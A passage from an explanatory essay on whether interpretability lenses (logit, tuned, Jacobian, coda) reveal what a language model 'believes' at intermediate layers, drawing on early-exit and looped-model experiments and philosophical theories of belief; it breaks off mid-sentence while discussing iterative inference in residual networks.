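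A test in the Anthropic paper shows how much the choice of lens matters. It uses a question whose answer is "red" and that requires identifying Mars first. Partway through the network, the tuned lens already gave "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color" and somewhat later "Mars", and the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens matched the model's actual next-token distribution best at every depth, while the Jacobian lens matched it worst through most of the network. The paper regards this as a feature of the Jacobian lens, whose purpose is to expose intermediate steps. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* likewise treats the tuned and Jacobian lenses as complementary. That is reasonable for tools, but it leaves "what the model would output at this layer" with at least three answers, and the most accurate prediction comes from the lens that was least informative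 about the intermediate steps.

### How strong the decoder may be

One might hope to settle the matter by choosing the most powerful lens. This fails for a simple reason. The model's output at position *t* depends on the layer-ℓ states at that position and all earlier ones, and on nothing else:

$$p_t = G_\ell\big(h_{\ell,1}, \ldots, h_{\ell,t}\big)$$

The function *G*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the rest of the network. If a decoder may be any function of these states, it can be *G*<sub>ℓ</sub> itself, which returns the final output exactly. This works at every layer, including layer 0, where the states hold only the input tokens. In the made-up example from the beginning, the full network gave "Paris" 0.95, while the logit lens at layer 10 gave "Rome" 0.73. An unrestricted decoder would give "Paris" 0.95 at every layer. The prediction trajectory would then be flat, and the answer would seem to be settled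 before the network computed anything.

Researchers who use *probes*, small classifiers trained to detect a property such as part of speech in a hidden state, ran into this problem before the debate about lenses. The general principle is the *data processing inequality*, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) concludes that if a feature can be decoded at a late stage, an unrestricted probe can also decode it at every earlier one. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) recounts a stronger version, in which a network's representations contain, under mild conditions, exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence.

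Lenses are usually applied to only one position. The vector at the last position does not determine the output, since later layers can still bring in information from other positions. An unrestricted decoder of that single vector would return the average of the model's final outputs over all texts that produce it. At layer 0, this would be a guess based on the last token alone. The resulting trajectory would no longer be flat, but it would track how much information about the final output has reached that position, regardless of how that information is encoded.

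A prediction at a given depth exists only relative to a limited decoder, and researchers disagree about how limited the decoder should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some want the simplest possible probe, so that success reflects the representation and not the probe's own abilities, while others want the most expressive one, because a weak probe underestimates what the representation contains. The paper reconstructs the inputs of layers, starting with a linear decoder and then trying larger ones to see how much more they recover. It also trains decoders on shuffled targets to measure how much they can fit when the targets are unrelated to the representations, and it presents its results as relative to the decoder. Few studies of lenses include a comparison of this kind.

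*Conditional probing* (2021) suggests treating the form of the probe as a hypothesis about how a network encodes something. On this reading, the logit lens is the hypothesis that middle layers encode predictions in the last layer's coordinates. The tuned lens is the hypothesis that middle layers encode predictions in coordinates that one fixed affine map can convert to the last layer's for all texts. Either hypothesis can be true at one layer and false at another.

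*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes a less arbitrary limit. To find out what information a component of the network could use, a researcher should give the probe the same architecture as that component. This makes sense for many questions, but it doesn't determine which lens to use. Layer 21 receives the state after layer 20, but it doesn't produce a distribution over words. Only the output step does, and in a normal run it never receives the layer-20 state directly. Adding the layers in between would give it a suitable input, but the result is *G*<sub>ℓ</sub> again.

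The choice of decoder changes the depth at which a model appears to have its answer. *AdaDecode* (2025), a method for generating text faster, starts from the observation that the ordinary output step, applied to middle layers, gives mostly low probabilities to the tokens the model goes on to generate. The method adds new output matrices at some middle layers and trains them to match the final predictions. Many tokens then have confident predictions at middle layers, even though the rest of the model is frozen. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) gets more accurate predictions from middle layers without training a decoder, by continuing through the upper layers with only two tokens, the start token and a candidate answer. This also strengthens the decoder, but by using part of the model's own later computation.

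These readings are still not arbitrary, just as a distance is a fact even though it depends on a starting point. A tuned lens applies one fixed affine map to every text, so it has little capacity to compute each answer itself. If it recovers the final answer at layer 20 across widely varied texts, the first 20 layers have probably done much of the computation specific to each text. This is the best argument for taking the tuned lens seriously, but it is unclear how often the map succeeds by exploiting correlations, as in the example of France and Paris. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses both the logit lens and the tuned lens, says that such readouts measure how accessible a prediction is to a given decoder and do not by themselves identify the layers that compute it.

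### Whose prediction it is

A lens reading is the exact output of a different, shorter network. Applying the logit lens at layer 20 of the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, is the same as deleting the last 28 layers and running the rest. OpenAI trained those 20 layers only as the lower part of the full network, and training favored outputs that the upper layers could use.

With the tuned lens, the network consists of the first 20 layers, a map with about 2.6 million parameters fitted by the researchers, and the original output step. Belrose and colleagues compare this to *model stitching*, which joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another with an affine map in between. The stitched network has been trained, but part of that training happened after the original model was finished, and the original model never uses the map it produced.

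"If she had to answer now, she would say Rome" can be true of someone who is still thinking, and it tells us something about her because she is able to answer at any time. An ordinary transformer can't answer at layer 20 unless someone rebuilds it, and neither its design nor its training favours one way of rebuilding it over another. The counterfactual is therefore about the whole model only to the extent that different reasonable ways of cutting it short give the same result. They usually do near the last layer but often don't in the middle, as the Mars example shows.

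### Networks with real exits

Some networks do have the ability to stop early. Their developers want to save computing time by ending the calculation once an easy word is settled, so they train the middle layers to produce usable outputs. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) gives the usual training objective, a weighted sum of the prediction errors at all layers:

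$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_i \mathcal{L}_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_i = 1$$

Here ℒ<sub>i</sub> is the penalty for the prediction made from layer *i*, and α<sub>i</sub> is its weight. An ordinary model is the special case where the last layer has all the weight. If layer 20 has some weight, training penalizes errors in its prediction, and the finished system can output that prediction. The prediction can still be poor. When T5-large, an older Google model, exited after its first few layers, its performance dropped notably, and it produced such long sentences that exiting early made it slower overall.

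Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly compare trained exits with the logit lens in *SOLO*. They split a 24-layer model into two or four modules and trained each to predict the next word through its own small head, with no training signal passing back from later modules. All heads share the last module's output matrix. At depths of 8, 14 and 20 layers, the exits' top prediction matched the final top prediction of an ordinarily trained model of the same size (1.3 billion parameters) 71 to 75% of the time. The logit lens, applied to the ordinary model at the same depths, matched it only 16 to 51% of the time. These depths include the two transformer layers in each head, so the exits had no more layers than the lens did.

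A smaller experiment by the same team shows that a lens can miss predictions that modules were trained to make. In one variant, each module learned to predict the next word through its own output matrix. The researchers then decoded every module's state with the last module's matrix, which amounts to the logit lens. Before the last module, the top word matched the logit lens's reading of an ordinary model at the same depth in only about 10 to 25% of cases, compared with 60 to 75% when the modules had shared one matrix during training. The modules with their own matrices had learned to predict words, but in formats that the last module's matrix could not decode.

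The team also built the rotation example into a real network. They gave all modules the same output matrix but applied a different random rotation to it for each module. With purely linear heads, this raised the model's perplexity from about 76 to 89. (*Perplexity* measures uncertainty about the next word; a value of 76 is like choosing among 76 equally likely words.) Each module adds to the vector it receives, so it inherits the coordinates of earlier modules, and later modules have to convert between them. This supports nostalgebraist's explanation of why networks tend to keep to one set of coordinates. It also shows that networks can still function, though less well, when training forces them to use different ones.

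A commenter on the original logit lens post suggested training every layer to output its best prediction of the next token, so that it couldn't carry hidden data for later layers, and expected such a model to perform very poorly. Yin and colleagues' models are fairly close to this idea and perform reasonably well. With four modules, their average accuracy on standard tests was within one percentage point of ordinary training, although perplexity was 6 to 11% higher. But each module spans six layers, and the layers inside it can still pass on information that doesn't resemble a prediction.

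*Looped* models offer another kind of exit. They run the same block of layers several times, and the output step can produce a distribution after each pass. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) describes a family of looped models called Ouro, which also have a learned gate that computes, after each pass, the probability of stopping there. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three passes, the model stops after the first with probability 0.2, after the second with 0.4, after the third with 0.2, and otherwise runs the fourth and last. In these models, "the model would output this here" describes something that happens in ordinary use, and the model's own gate determines when.

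Even with an output step that fits, an early pass may not give useful output. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) never lets Ouro stop after one pass, because Ouro's developers did not train it to give useful output that early. Exits from the second pass on work well. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, varying the number of passes from token to token gave higher accuracy than a fixed number with the same average.

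Even when a model really exits at a given depth, the "this" in "output this" could mean its top answer or its whole probability distribution. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, tracked the scores that looped models gave to multiple-choice options after each pass. The top option often stayed the same while the scores kept changing. All the scores may move together, the leader may extend its lead, or a distant option may gain without catching up. In each case the model would give the same answer at both depths but with different probabilities. Whether its belief has settled therefore depends on whether the belief is taken to be the answer or the whole distribution.

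### Two decoders on Huginn

The looped model Huginn, introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), allows lenses to be checked against real exits. It has eight layers: two that process the input (the prelude), four that form the loop (R1 to R4), and two that turn the result into a prediction (the *coda*). During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of about 32, and the model had to predict the next word after however many loops were run. The coda's output after a complete loop is therefore a trained output, except perhaps after the first few loops, since training would rarely have stopped that early.

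Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, ran Huginn with 16 loops on 100 small arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. They decoded the state after every layer in two ways. One was the logit lens. The other, which they call the *coda lens*, first passes the state through the two coda layers. The two decoders gave almost opposite results:

| State after | Logit lens, top tokens in an example | Coda lens, top tokens in the same example |
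|---|---|---|
| R1 | "5", "3", "1", "answer", "None" | "answer", "answers", "tru", "clarification", "spa" |
| R4 | "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

The pattern held across the problems. After R4, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens were numbers or the beginnings of numbers, and almost none of the logit lens's were. After R1 and R2, the logit lens produced many numbers and the coda lens virtually none. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs because its output goes to both the coda and the next round of the loop, and they conclude that researchers have to check for each layer whether a lens applies.

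Huginn's training shows which decoder to trust for the states after R4. If the run had ended there, the model would have passed the state to the coda and produced a number, though often the wrong one, since Huginn solves only 19% of these problems. A researcher with only the logit lens would have to conclude that the model was considering "friendships" as the answer to an arithmetic problem, and that it lost track of numbers once in every loop and recovered them one layer later. After R1, the logit lens gives digits and the coda lens gives words about answering. There is no such test to decide between them, because Huginn never produces an output from that point.

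## What a state must do to count as a belief

Huginn's trained exit shows what the model would output after each complete loop, but not whether a model that would output "6" believes that the answer is 6. Saying that a model believes at layer 20 that the answer is Rome means claiming that the model has beliefs, that its layer-20 state contains one of them, and that the lens reads this state correctly. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A model might have beliefs that show in its answers even though no single layer contains them. A layer might contain a belief that the logit lens misreads because the layer uses rotated coordinates. And a lens might give exactly what the shortened network would output even if nothing in the network is a belief.

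A better lens can't settle whether there is a belief to read, because that depends on what beliefs are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. A person can believe that there is a coffee mug on the desk without thinking about it. What the person takes to be the case is a *proposition*, something that can be true or false. A lens gives probabilities for tokens, and a token such as "mug" is neither true nor false.

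### Predicting "flat"

After "People once thought the Earth was", a good language model should give "flat" a high probability. This predicts the text well, but it isn't a belief that the Earth is flat. The same model should predict "round" after "Satellite photographs show that the Earth is". If both predictions were beliefs about the planet, the model's beliefs would change from one sentence to the next. This problem arises even at the last layer, so better lenses for reading the intermediate layers cannot solve it.

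One could take the content of the belief from the whole sentence instead. "Flat" would then express the belief that people once thought the Earth was flat. This works for many plain statements, but not after "Don't let the space agencies fool you. The Earth is", where "flat" is again the best guess and the completed sentence is false. Often there is no sentence to believe, as when GPT-2 completed a word by continuing "an aut" with "oregressive".

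An actor who knows the script can predict every line of a play without believing any of them. Showing that a model believes what it predicts therefore requires evidence beyond the probability it assigns, and theories of belief differ about what that evidence would be.

### Dispositions and the best interpretation

Dispositional theories explain belief by what a believer tends to do. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief tends to say so when asked, go to the fridge when they want a beer, conclude that there is something in the fridge, and feel surprised if the beer is gone. People associate a similar cluster of behaviour, experience and inference with every belief, and on this account someone has a belief if they match its cluster well enough. No single disposition is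 necessary or sufficient, and someone with only some of them may be in between believing and not believing. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that this version of dispositionalism fails, but the cluster is still a useful list of what normally accompanies a belief.

A decoded prediction covers very little of that list. If a middle state gives "flat" a high score, it has at most a tendency to make the model say "flat", which is roughly what the Jacobian lens measures. A belief that the Earth is flat would also have to affect what the model says about horizons, flight routes and ships, and which conclusions it draws from other statements. (Whether a model could have the experiences on the list is a separate dispute.)

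Schwitzgebel allows that a person can still hold a belief when particular, unusual circumstances keep the matching disposition from showing itself. If Joe keeps quiet about his beer because speaking would set off a bomb, he still believes that it is there. A defender might make the same excuse when later layers replace "Rome" with "Paris", saying that the layer-20 state was disposed to produce "Rome" but was prevented from doing so. But in an ordinary transformer the later layers run every time, so the excuse would apply to every case and leave no normal circumstances in which the disposition could show itself.

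*Interpretationism* also starts from behaviour, but it identifies a system's beliefs as those an observer must ascribe to make sense of that behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a method in which the observer treats the system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. To believe something is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. For example, an observer can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it "knows" that doing so would later lose it a rook. An observer can also predict that a lectern will stay put because it "believes" it is at the centre of the civilized world and "wants" to stay there. But the ascription has to add predictive power, and everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put.

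On this view, beliefs belong to the system that acts, and an ordinary transformer acts only through its output. If a model predicts "Rome" at layer 20 but answers "Paris", the best interpretation of it includes a belief about Paris, because a belief about Rome would not explain anything the model does. A shortened network that ends at layer 20 could be interpreted as having its own beliefs, but they would not be the full model's. Looped models such as Ouro are a better case for intermediate beliefs, because they can produce outputs at several depths.

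Lens readings can be useful, as in the restart method of *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, but that method doesn't involve reasoning about what a rational agent with certain beliefs would do. Dennett's test requires a case where such reasoning, applied to a middle layer, predicts something an observer would otherwise miss.

Interpretationists also ascribe beliefs and desires together. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to believe a claim is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the claim were true. For example, the belief that there is beer in the fridge leads a person to go there only if they want a drink. So anyone who ascribes beliefs to a language model, or to a single layer of one, must also say what it wants.

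Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that whole models have beliefs. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to explain the answers by one set of goals and beliefs. They offer two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one instance has the goal of playing chess and another has the goal of writing a poem. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Chalmers suggests that a model whose verdict on an issue depends on the prompt may lack a stable belief about it, much as in Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

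Neither reply carries over easily to the layers of a single run. If each layer were a separate agent, "Rome" at layer 20 and "Paris" at layer 40 would be a disagreement between two agents, and neither would have updated its belief. A middle layer of an ordinary transformer also gives no answers of its own, so it has no answer that could differ from its belief.

### Internal states with the right role

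Many philosophers think that a belief is more definite than a pattern in behaviour. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) calls *representationalism* probably the dominant model. On this view, as Goldstein and Levinstein put it, a system believes a proposition if it has an internal state that represents the proposition and plays the right causal role. This is the most promising theory for the belief reading because it defines belief in terms of internal states, which the lens is used to examine.

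Chalmers divides theories of what a state represents into two types. According to *information* theories, a state represents what it correlates with, so a neuron represents edges if edges make it fire. According to *use* theories, what a state represents depends on its effects. Many philosophers combine the two. The tuned lens resembles an information theory and the Jacobian lens resembles a use theory, except that the tuned lens relies on correlations with the model's own output rather than with the world.

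A state can represent something without being a belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about animals. People can also imagine a proposition, or suppose it for the sake of argument, without believing it. Requiring a belief to have the right causal role is supposed to rule out such cases, and the philosopher Stephen Stich has the most useful account of that role.

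*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) uses the term *subdoxastic* for states that help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. Native speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical, presumably because their minds store information about grammar, but they cannot state the rules. In an experiment on depth perception, people looked at two patterns of random dots, one with each eye. The patterns were identical except that a section of one was shifted sideways, and this section seemed to float in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system must have measured the shift, but the viewers knew only that some dots looked nearer than others. In another experiment, men found a woman more attractive in a photograph altered to enlarge her pupils, but they couldn't say why.

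Stich thinks that two features separate beliefs from such states. People can normally become aware of a belief and report it. Beliefs are also *inferentially integrated*, meaning almost any belief can combine with others to lead to almost any further belief. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken if she also believes that the rule belongs to English grammar, but not if her mind merely stores the rule and uses it to understand speech. The stored rule has the right content, but it leads only to a narrow range of conclusions about sentences.

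Many states in a transformer look subdoxastic by this standard. In the "Mary" circuit, as far as Wang and colleagues traced it, the signal that a name has occurred twice only directs attention away from "John". A decoded prediction could be just as isolated. To show that the "basketball" prediction at the end of "Michael Jordan" is not, one would check whether the same state also helps the model say how many players are on Jordan's team, infer that he is probably tall, and report his sport when asked. If it only raised the score of "basketball" after "plays the sport of", it would resemble the stored grammar rule.

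A later discussion, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who can consciously judge that a grammatical principle holds but cannot draw conclusions from it. Similarly, a language model could have a state that it can put into words on request but that plays no part in its other answers. That state would count as a belief by one of Stich's two features but not by the other.

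The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that states very early in perception are beliefs. Perceivers infer where objects are, the inference starts with the stimulation of the retina, and inference is a relation between beliefs, so retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich agrees that there is probably inference at this level, but he concludes that inference can involve states other than beliefs. Harman's view would make it very easy for a network's states to count as beliefs. Every hidden state that feeds a later inference would be one, including the input vectors at layer 0, and we would need another word for states like the linguist's opinion of Chomsky.

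### Four criteria for language models

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) turn the representational view into four criteria, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look for an internal mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or assigns them a level of confidence, and that helps determine the model's output. Such a mechanism differs in kind from a list of likely next words. A state can meet each criterion to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

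*Accuracy* means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer. If they are credences, they should do well under a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which scores forecasts so that forecasters expect to do best by stating their real probabilities. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well.

A probe can be accurate on one set of sentences without tracking truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect from hidden states whether a sentence was true, and the probes did very well on sentences without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Prompts like the one about what people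 once thought could provide a similar test for a lens. If the lens gave the true answer after plain statements but "flat" after this prompt, it would be tracking likely text.

*Coherence* requires beliefs to be roughly consistent, or credences to roughly obey the laws of probability. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to be rich enough that if it covers "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it also covers the two joined by "and".

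Softmax makes decoded predictions sum to one, but this is not the kind of coherence that beliefs need. Suppose that after "The Earth is" a lens gives "round" 0.5 and "spherical" 0.3. These numbers make sense as predictions, since only one token can come next, but not as credences about the Earth, because someone who is sure that it is a ball should be nearly certain of both. Softmax can't give two tokens 0.95 each. The distribution also has no entry for "not flat" or for "round and mostly covered by water", so it doesn't meet the demand for richness.

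Coherence alone would not be enough for a state to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein note that "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to verify" can follow the same patterns as "this is true", so a probe that tests only for consistency may detect one of these properties instead of truth.

*Uniformity* requires the same way of decoding to work across subjects, so that a method developed on cities also works on numbers or job applicants. There is some evidence against uniformity in language models. Marks and Tegmark found cases in which the direction separating true from false statements differed between statements about cities and their negations. A lens applies the same procedure to every text, but that does little to establish uniformity if the results mean different things in different texts. For example, "flat" can be a report of an old opinion in one text and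 a description of a tyre in another.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement. If a model tracked the truth in a different way for every subject, it would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not find them systematically. They also allow beliefs to appear at different layers for different kinds of sentence. Marks and Tegmark's probes worked better at later layers for logically more complex sentences, as one would expect if the model evaluates A and B separately before it evaluates "A and B". A theory that predicted where to look for each kind of sentence could still count as uniform. The belief reading of lenses is simpler, since it assumes that every layer has a belief and that the belief is always about the next word.

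*Use* means that the model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief. In a made-up case from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model internally represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and a user who is about to go out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. If a researcher pushes the representation towards "false" and the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the model was using the representation as a belief.

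The test is hard to apply because beliefs affect behaviour only in combination with other states. If a researcher changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is", but no such simple rule links a belief to an output. A model that deceives a user benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it gives different answers. The copied state in the Eiffel Tower demonstration clearly affected the output, but that is far from enough to show that the model took the decoded word "France" to be true and relied on it.

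### Whether a text predictor can aim at the truth

These tests all concern what a state does, whereas Hofweber and colleagues consider what it is supposed to do. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if they aren't one, but a belief with the same content is defective simply because it is false. The standard for a model that has only learned to predict text is how well it matches its training text. Such a model may contain a detailed and accurate representation of the world, but an inaccurate one would meet that standard better if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models of this kind do not generally have beliefs, even if they represent the world.

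They reach a different conclusion about models that developers have trained further with human ratings of their answers. The ratings can reward truthfulness, so truth can become part of the internal states' function. Cameras, or training texts that developers chose because they were true, might have the same effect. GPT-2, in which nostalgebraist looked for what the model "believes" after each step, had none of these, so on this account it probably had no beliefs at any layer.

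The argument about text predictors is not conclusive. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a similar objection, that a language model can't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. They reply by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, and people came to track the truth, at least in some areas, because it helped them do so. A system's overall goal doesn't determine the means it uses, so a model trained to predict sequences could also track the truth because it helps with prediction.

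Hofweber and colleagues can accept that a text predictor tracks the truth as a means of predicting text, since they argue that this doesn't change its standard of correctness. But means often have standards of their own. A heart contributes to survival by pumping blood, and a heart that doesn't pump is defective even if a machine keeps the person alive. If training kept a certain mechanism in a network because it got facts right, one could likewise say that the mechanism is for getting facts right. The belief claim would then depend on the history of particular mechanisms, which a lens doesn't show.

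Chalmers avoids part of the dispute with what he calls *generalized propositional attitudes*. These include any state that represents things as being a certain way or represents a goal, whether or not the system has a mind. A thermostat can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. In this sense a language model can surely have attitudes too.

Even the broader category doesn't make a decoded word an attitude. Chalmers stresses that concepts are not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, decoding "flat" at layer 20 doesn't show what is flat, or whether the model asserts it, denies it or ascribes it to someone else. Chalmers also calls it "tricky" to say whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world.

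Dennett suggests that a simple thermostat has no real beliefs about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently. If it also had eyes, a knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, it would become harder to use for anything else, until its states could only sensibly be about the temperature of rooms. By this standard, a state that only raises the score of the word "flat" is about text, while one that also shapes the model's answers about horizons, time zones and satellites is more plausibly about the Earth.

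### Credences about the next token

A defender of the belief reading could accept all this and say that the distribution is a credence about text. On this view, a model that gives "flat" a probability of 0.9 is 90% confident that the next token is "flat". That the next token is "flat" is a proposition, and the prediction about the Earth sentence is no longer a mistake. The proposal also fits how models learn. The usual training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. If a token follows in 70% of cases, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives it a probability of exactly 0.7. For propositions about the next token, matching the text is the same as being right, so the objection of Hofweber and colleagues is much weaker.

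On this reading, however, the beliefs are only about text. A change from "Rome" to "Paris" across layers shows the model revising its estimate of the next word, not its view of where a building stands. Herrmann and Levinstein want to measure beliefs so that people can check, for example, whether a model that recommends job applicants really has the reasons it gives, and they can't check this from a credence about tokens.

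The proposal also works much better for the last layer than for earlier layers. Ordinary training penalizes only the final output, so it doesn't correct a bad decoded prediction at layer 20 as long as later layers can use the state well. In networks with trained exits, it is reasonable to speak of a credence about the next token at each exit.

Even the final distribution is not always a forecast. When a program generates text, it picks the next token from the model's own distribution, so a probability of 0.9 is also the chance that the model will produce the word. People about to speak usually intend their next word rather than estimate it. Training on human ratings moves the distribution further from a forecast, because it raises the probability of answers that people like. The proposal therefore suits a plain text predictor processing someone else's text, such as GPT-2 with the GPT-3 abstract,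 better than it suits a modern chatbot.

Hofweber and colleagues take another route from tokens to propositions, for models that have beliefs in the first place. They ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, *as*(*p*), and of all the ways of disagreeing, *ds*(*p*). The credence is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

The division removes evasive answers. If the model agrees that the Earth is flat with probability 0.02, disagrees with probability 0.38 and otherwise declines to comment, its credence is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.38) = 0.05. The same model can give "flat" a probability of 0.9 as the next word after "People once thought the Earth was". This doesn't conflict with the credence of 0.05, because only the credence measures a belief about the Earth. Hofweber and colleagues add that the method captures only the beliefs a model reveals,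 and would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

One could apply the formula at every layer by taking the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from a lens. The "white-box belief reading" in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* does something similar when it appends a prompt for the final answer. This is closer to measuring belief than an ordinary lens reading is, but it describes how the model processes a question, not what the model was doing before anyone asked. Stich discusses the same problem with the photograph experiment. Some of the men might have noticed the larger pupils if someone had asked about them, but Stich thinks the question would then have caused them to form a belief rather than revealed one they already had.

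### A state that lasts one layer

People keep many of their beliefs for years, while the state after layer 20 lasts only until layer 21 adds its update, which may be too short for a belief. Chalmers distinguishes *dispositional* attitudes, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which people have even when asleep, from *occurrent* ones, which are active at a particular moment. In a network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the hidden states would encode occurrent ones. Since a lens reads hidden states, it could find at most an occurrent belief, which Chalmers thinks may be better called a "judgment". A model's weights could therefore encode the lasting belief that the Earth is round while one of its layers decodes to "flat".

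Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, and point out that philosophers agree much less about such requirements than about coherence at a single moment. The changes they discuss happen during training or as a model reads more text. To answer the worry that a system with fixed weights can't revise its beliefs, Goldstein and Levinstein likewise point to how models adapt to examples in a prompt. From one layer to the next, the text stays the same, though attention can still bring information from an earlier position to a later one. A state may therefore change because new information has reached it, or merely because the model has further processed what was already there. Judging whether such changes look like reasonable revisions requires looking at the whole sequence of states across layers.

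A brief state can still be a judgment, depending on how much it could have affected while it lasted. Someone who hears the doorbell may think it is the postman and see a second later that it is a neighbour. During that second, the thought could have made her look for a pen, call out that a parcel had come, or wonder what was in it.

A hidden state can have effects well beyond a single layer. Its vector normally stays in the residual stream, and when the model processes the rest of the text, the attention heads in layer 21 can read the layer-20 states of all earlier positions. A state can therefore influence the model's output hundreds of words later. But those heads pass on only some of the information in a state, and that part need not include the word that a lens shows.

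A token that ranks first at layer 20, drops out at layer 21 and affects nothing else is therefore a poor candidate for a belief, mainly because it has no effect on what the model does. In the question whose answer was "red", "Mars" is a better candidate. If the later layers really worked out the colour from it, the model drew a conclusion from something it represented only briefly. But "Mars" was not the model's prediction of the next word.

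## The argument from gradual refinement

"Mars" is one word in one test question. The best case for the belief reading rests on a much broader pattern, in which decoded predictions move gradually towards the model's output. It has four steps:

1. Successive layers refine one estimate instead of computing something new each time.
2. Decoded predictions come closer to the final prediction as depth increases.
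3. Each decoded prediction is therefore an earlier estimate of the quantity that the last layer estimates.
4. An estimate that a system holds at one stage and improves at the next is a provisional belief.

The first claim is the thesis of *iterative inference*. Researchers have tested the first two claims on many networks. The third claim follows only if the lens decodes the same estimate that the layers refine, and the earliest evidence for iterative inference was about something other than what the lens decodes.

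### Estimates of features in image networks

Residual networks, which add each layer's output to a running state as transformers do, first became popular for classifying images. Removing almost any layer from these networks did little harm, and shuffling layers in a 110-layer network raised the error only gradually. In a 15-layer network without additive connections, removing any layer raised the error on a ten-category test to about 90%, the level of random guessing. The usual view at the time, that every layer of a deep network computes a new and more abstract representation, fits only the second result, because removing a layer should then leave the next one with an input it can't use.

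Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed an explanation. The layers of such a network come in groups called stages. The first layer of a stage gives a rough version of a set of features, and the others improve it without changing what the features stand for. Let *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup> be the value of feature *i* after layer *k* of a stage, and *A*<sub>i</sub> the value towards which it converges. The condition is that the expected error is zero:

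$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[a_i^k - A_i\big] = 0$$

where *x* ranges over the inputs. Subtracting the conditions for two neighbouring layers shows that the average change per layer must also be zero. The errors on single images can still be large, as long as they cancel out.

The team checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network with four stages. The average error was close to zero in the first three stages, but the fourth stage underestimated its final values. In every stage, the spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer.

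This is weaker support than it may seem, because a process that refines nothing can produce the same result. Suppose each layer adds either 1 or −1 to a feature at random. The average difference from the final value is zero at every layer, and the standard deviation of that difference falls from 2 with four layers left to 1 with one layer left, because fewer random steps remain. The results of removing and shuffling layers are better evidence, since they show that a layer can still be useful when its input has skipped a layer that normally comes before it.

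But the estimates concern features, not the network's answer. One feature in an early stage responded to both light sources and shiny highlights after the first layer group, and almost only to highlights two groups later. That change refined the feature, not a prediction about whether the picture shows a cat or a lorry. Greff and colleagues also expect the features to change in kind between stages, so even they don't describe the whole network as refining one estimate.

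### From features to predictions

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, connected refinement to the output. Let ℒ(*h*) be the penalty the network would receive if its final classifier were applied directly to the state *h*. When the updates are small, the final penalty is approximately

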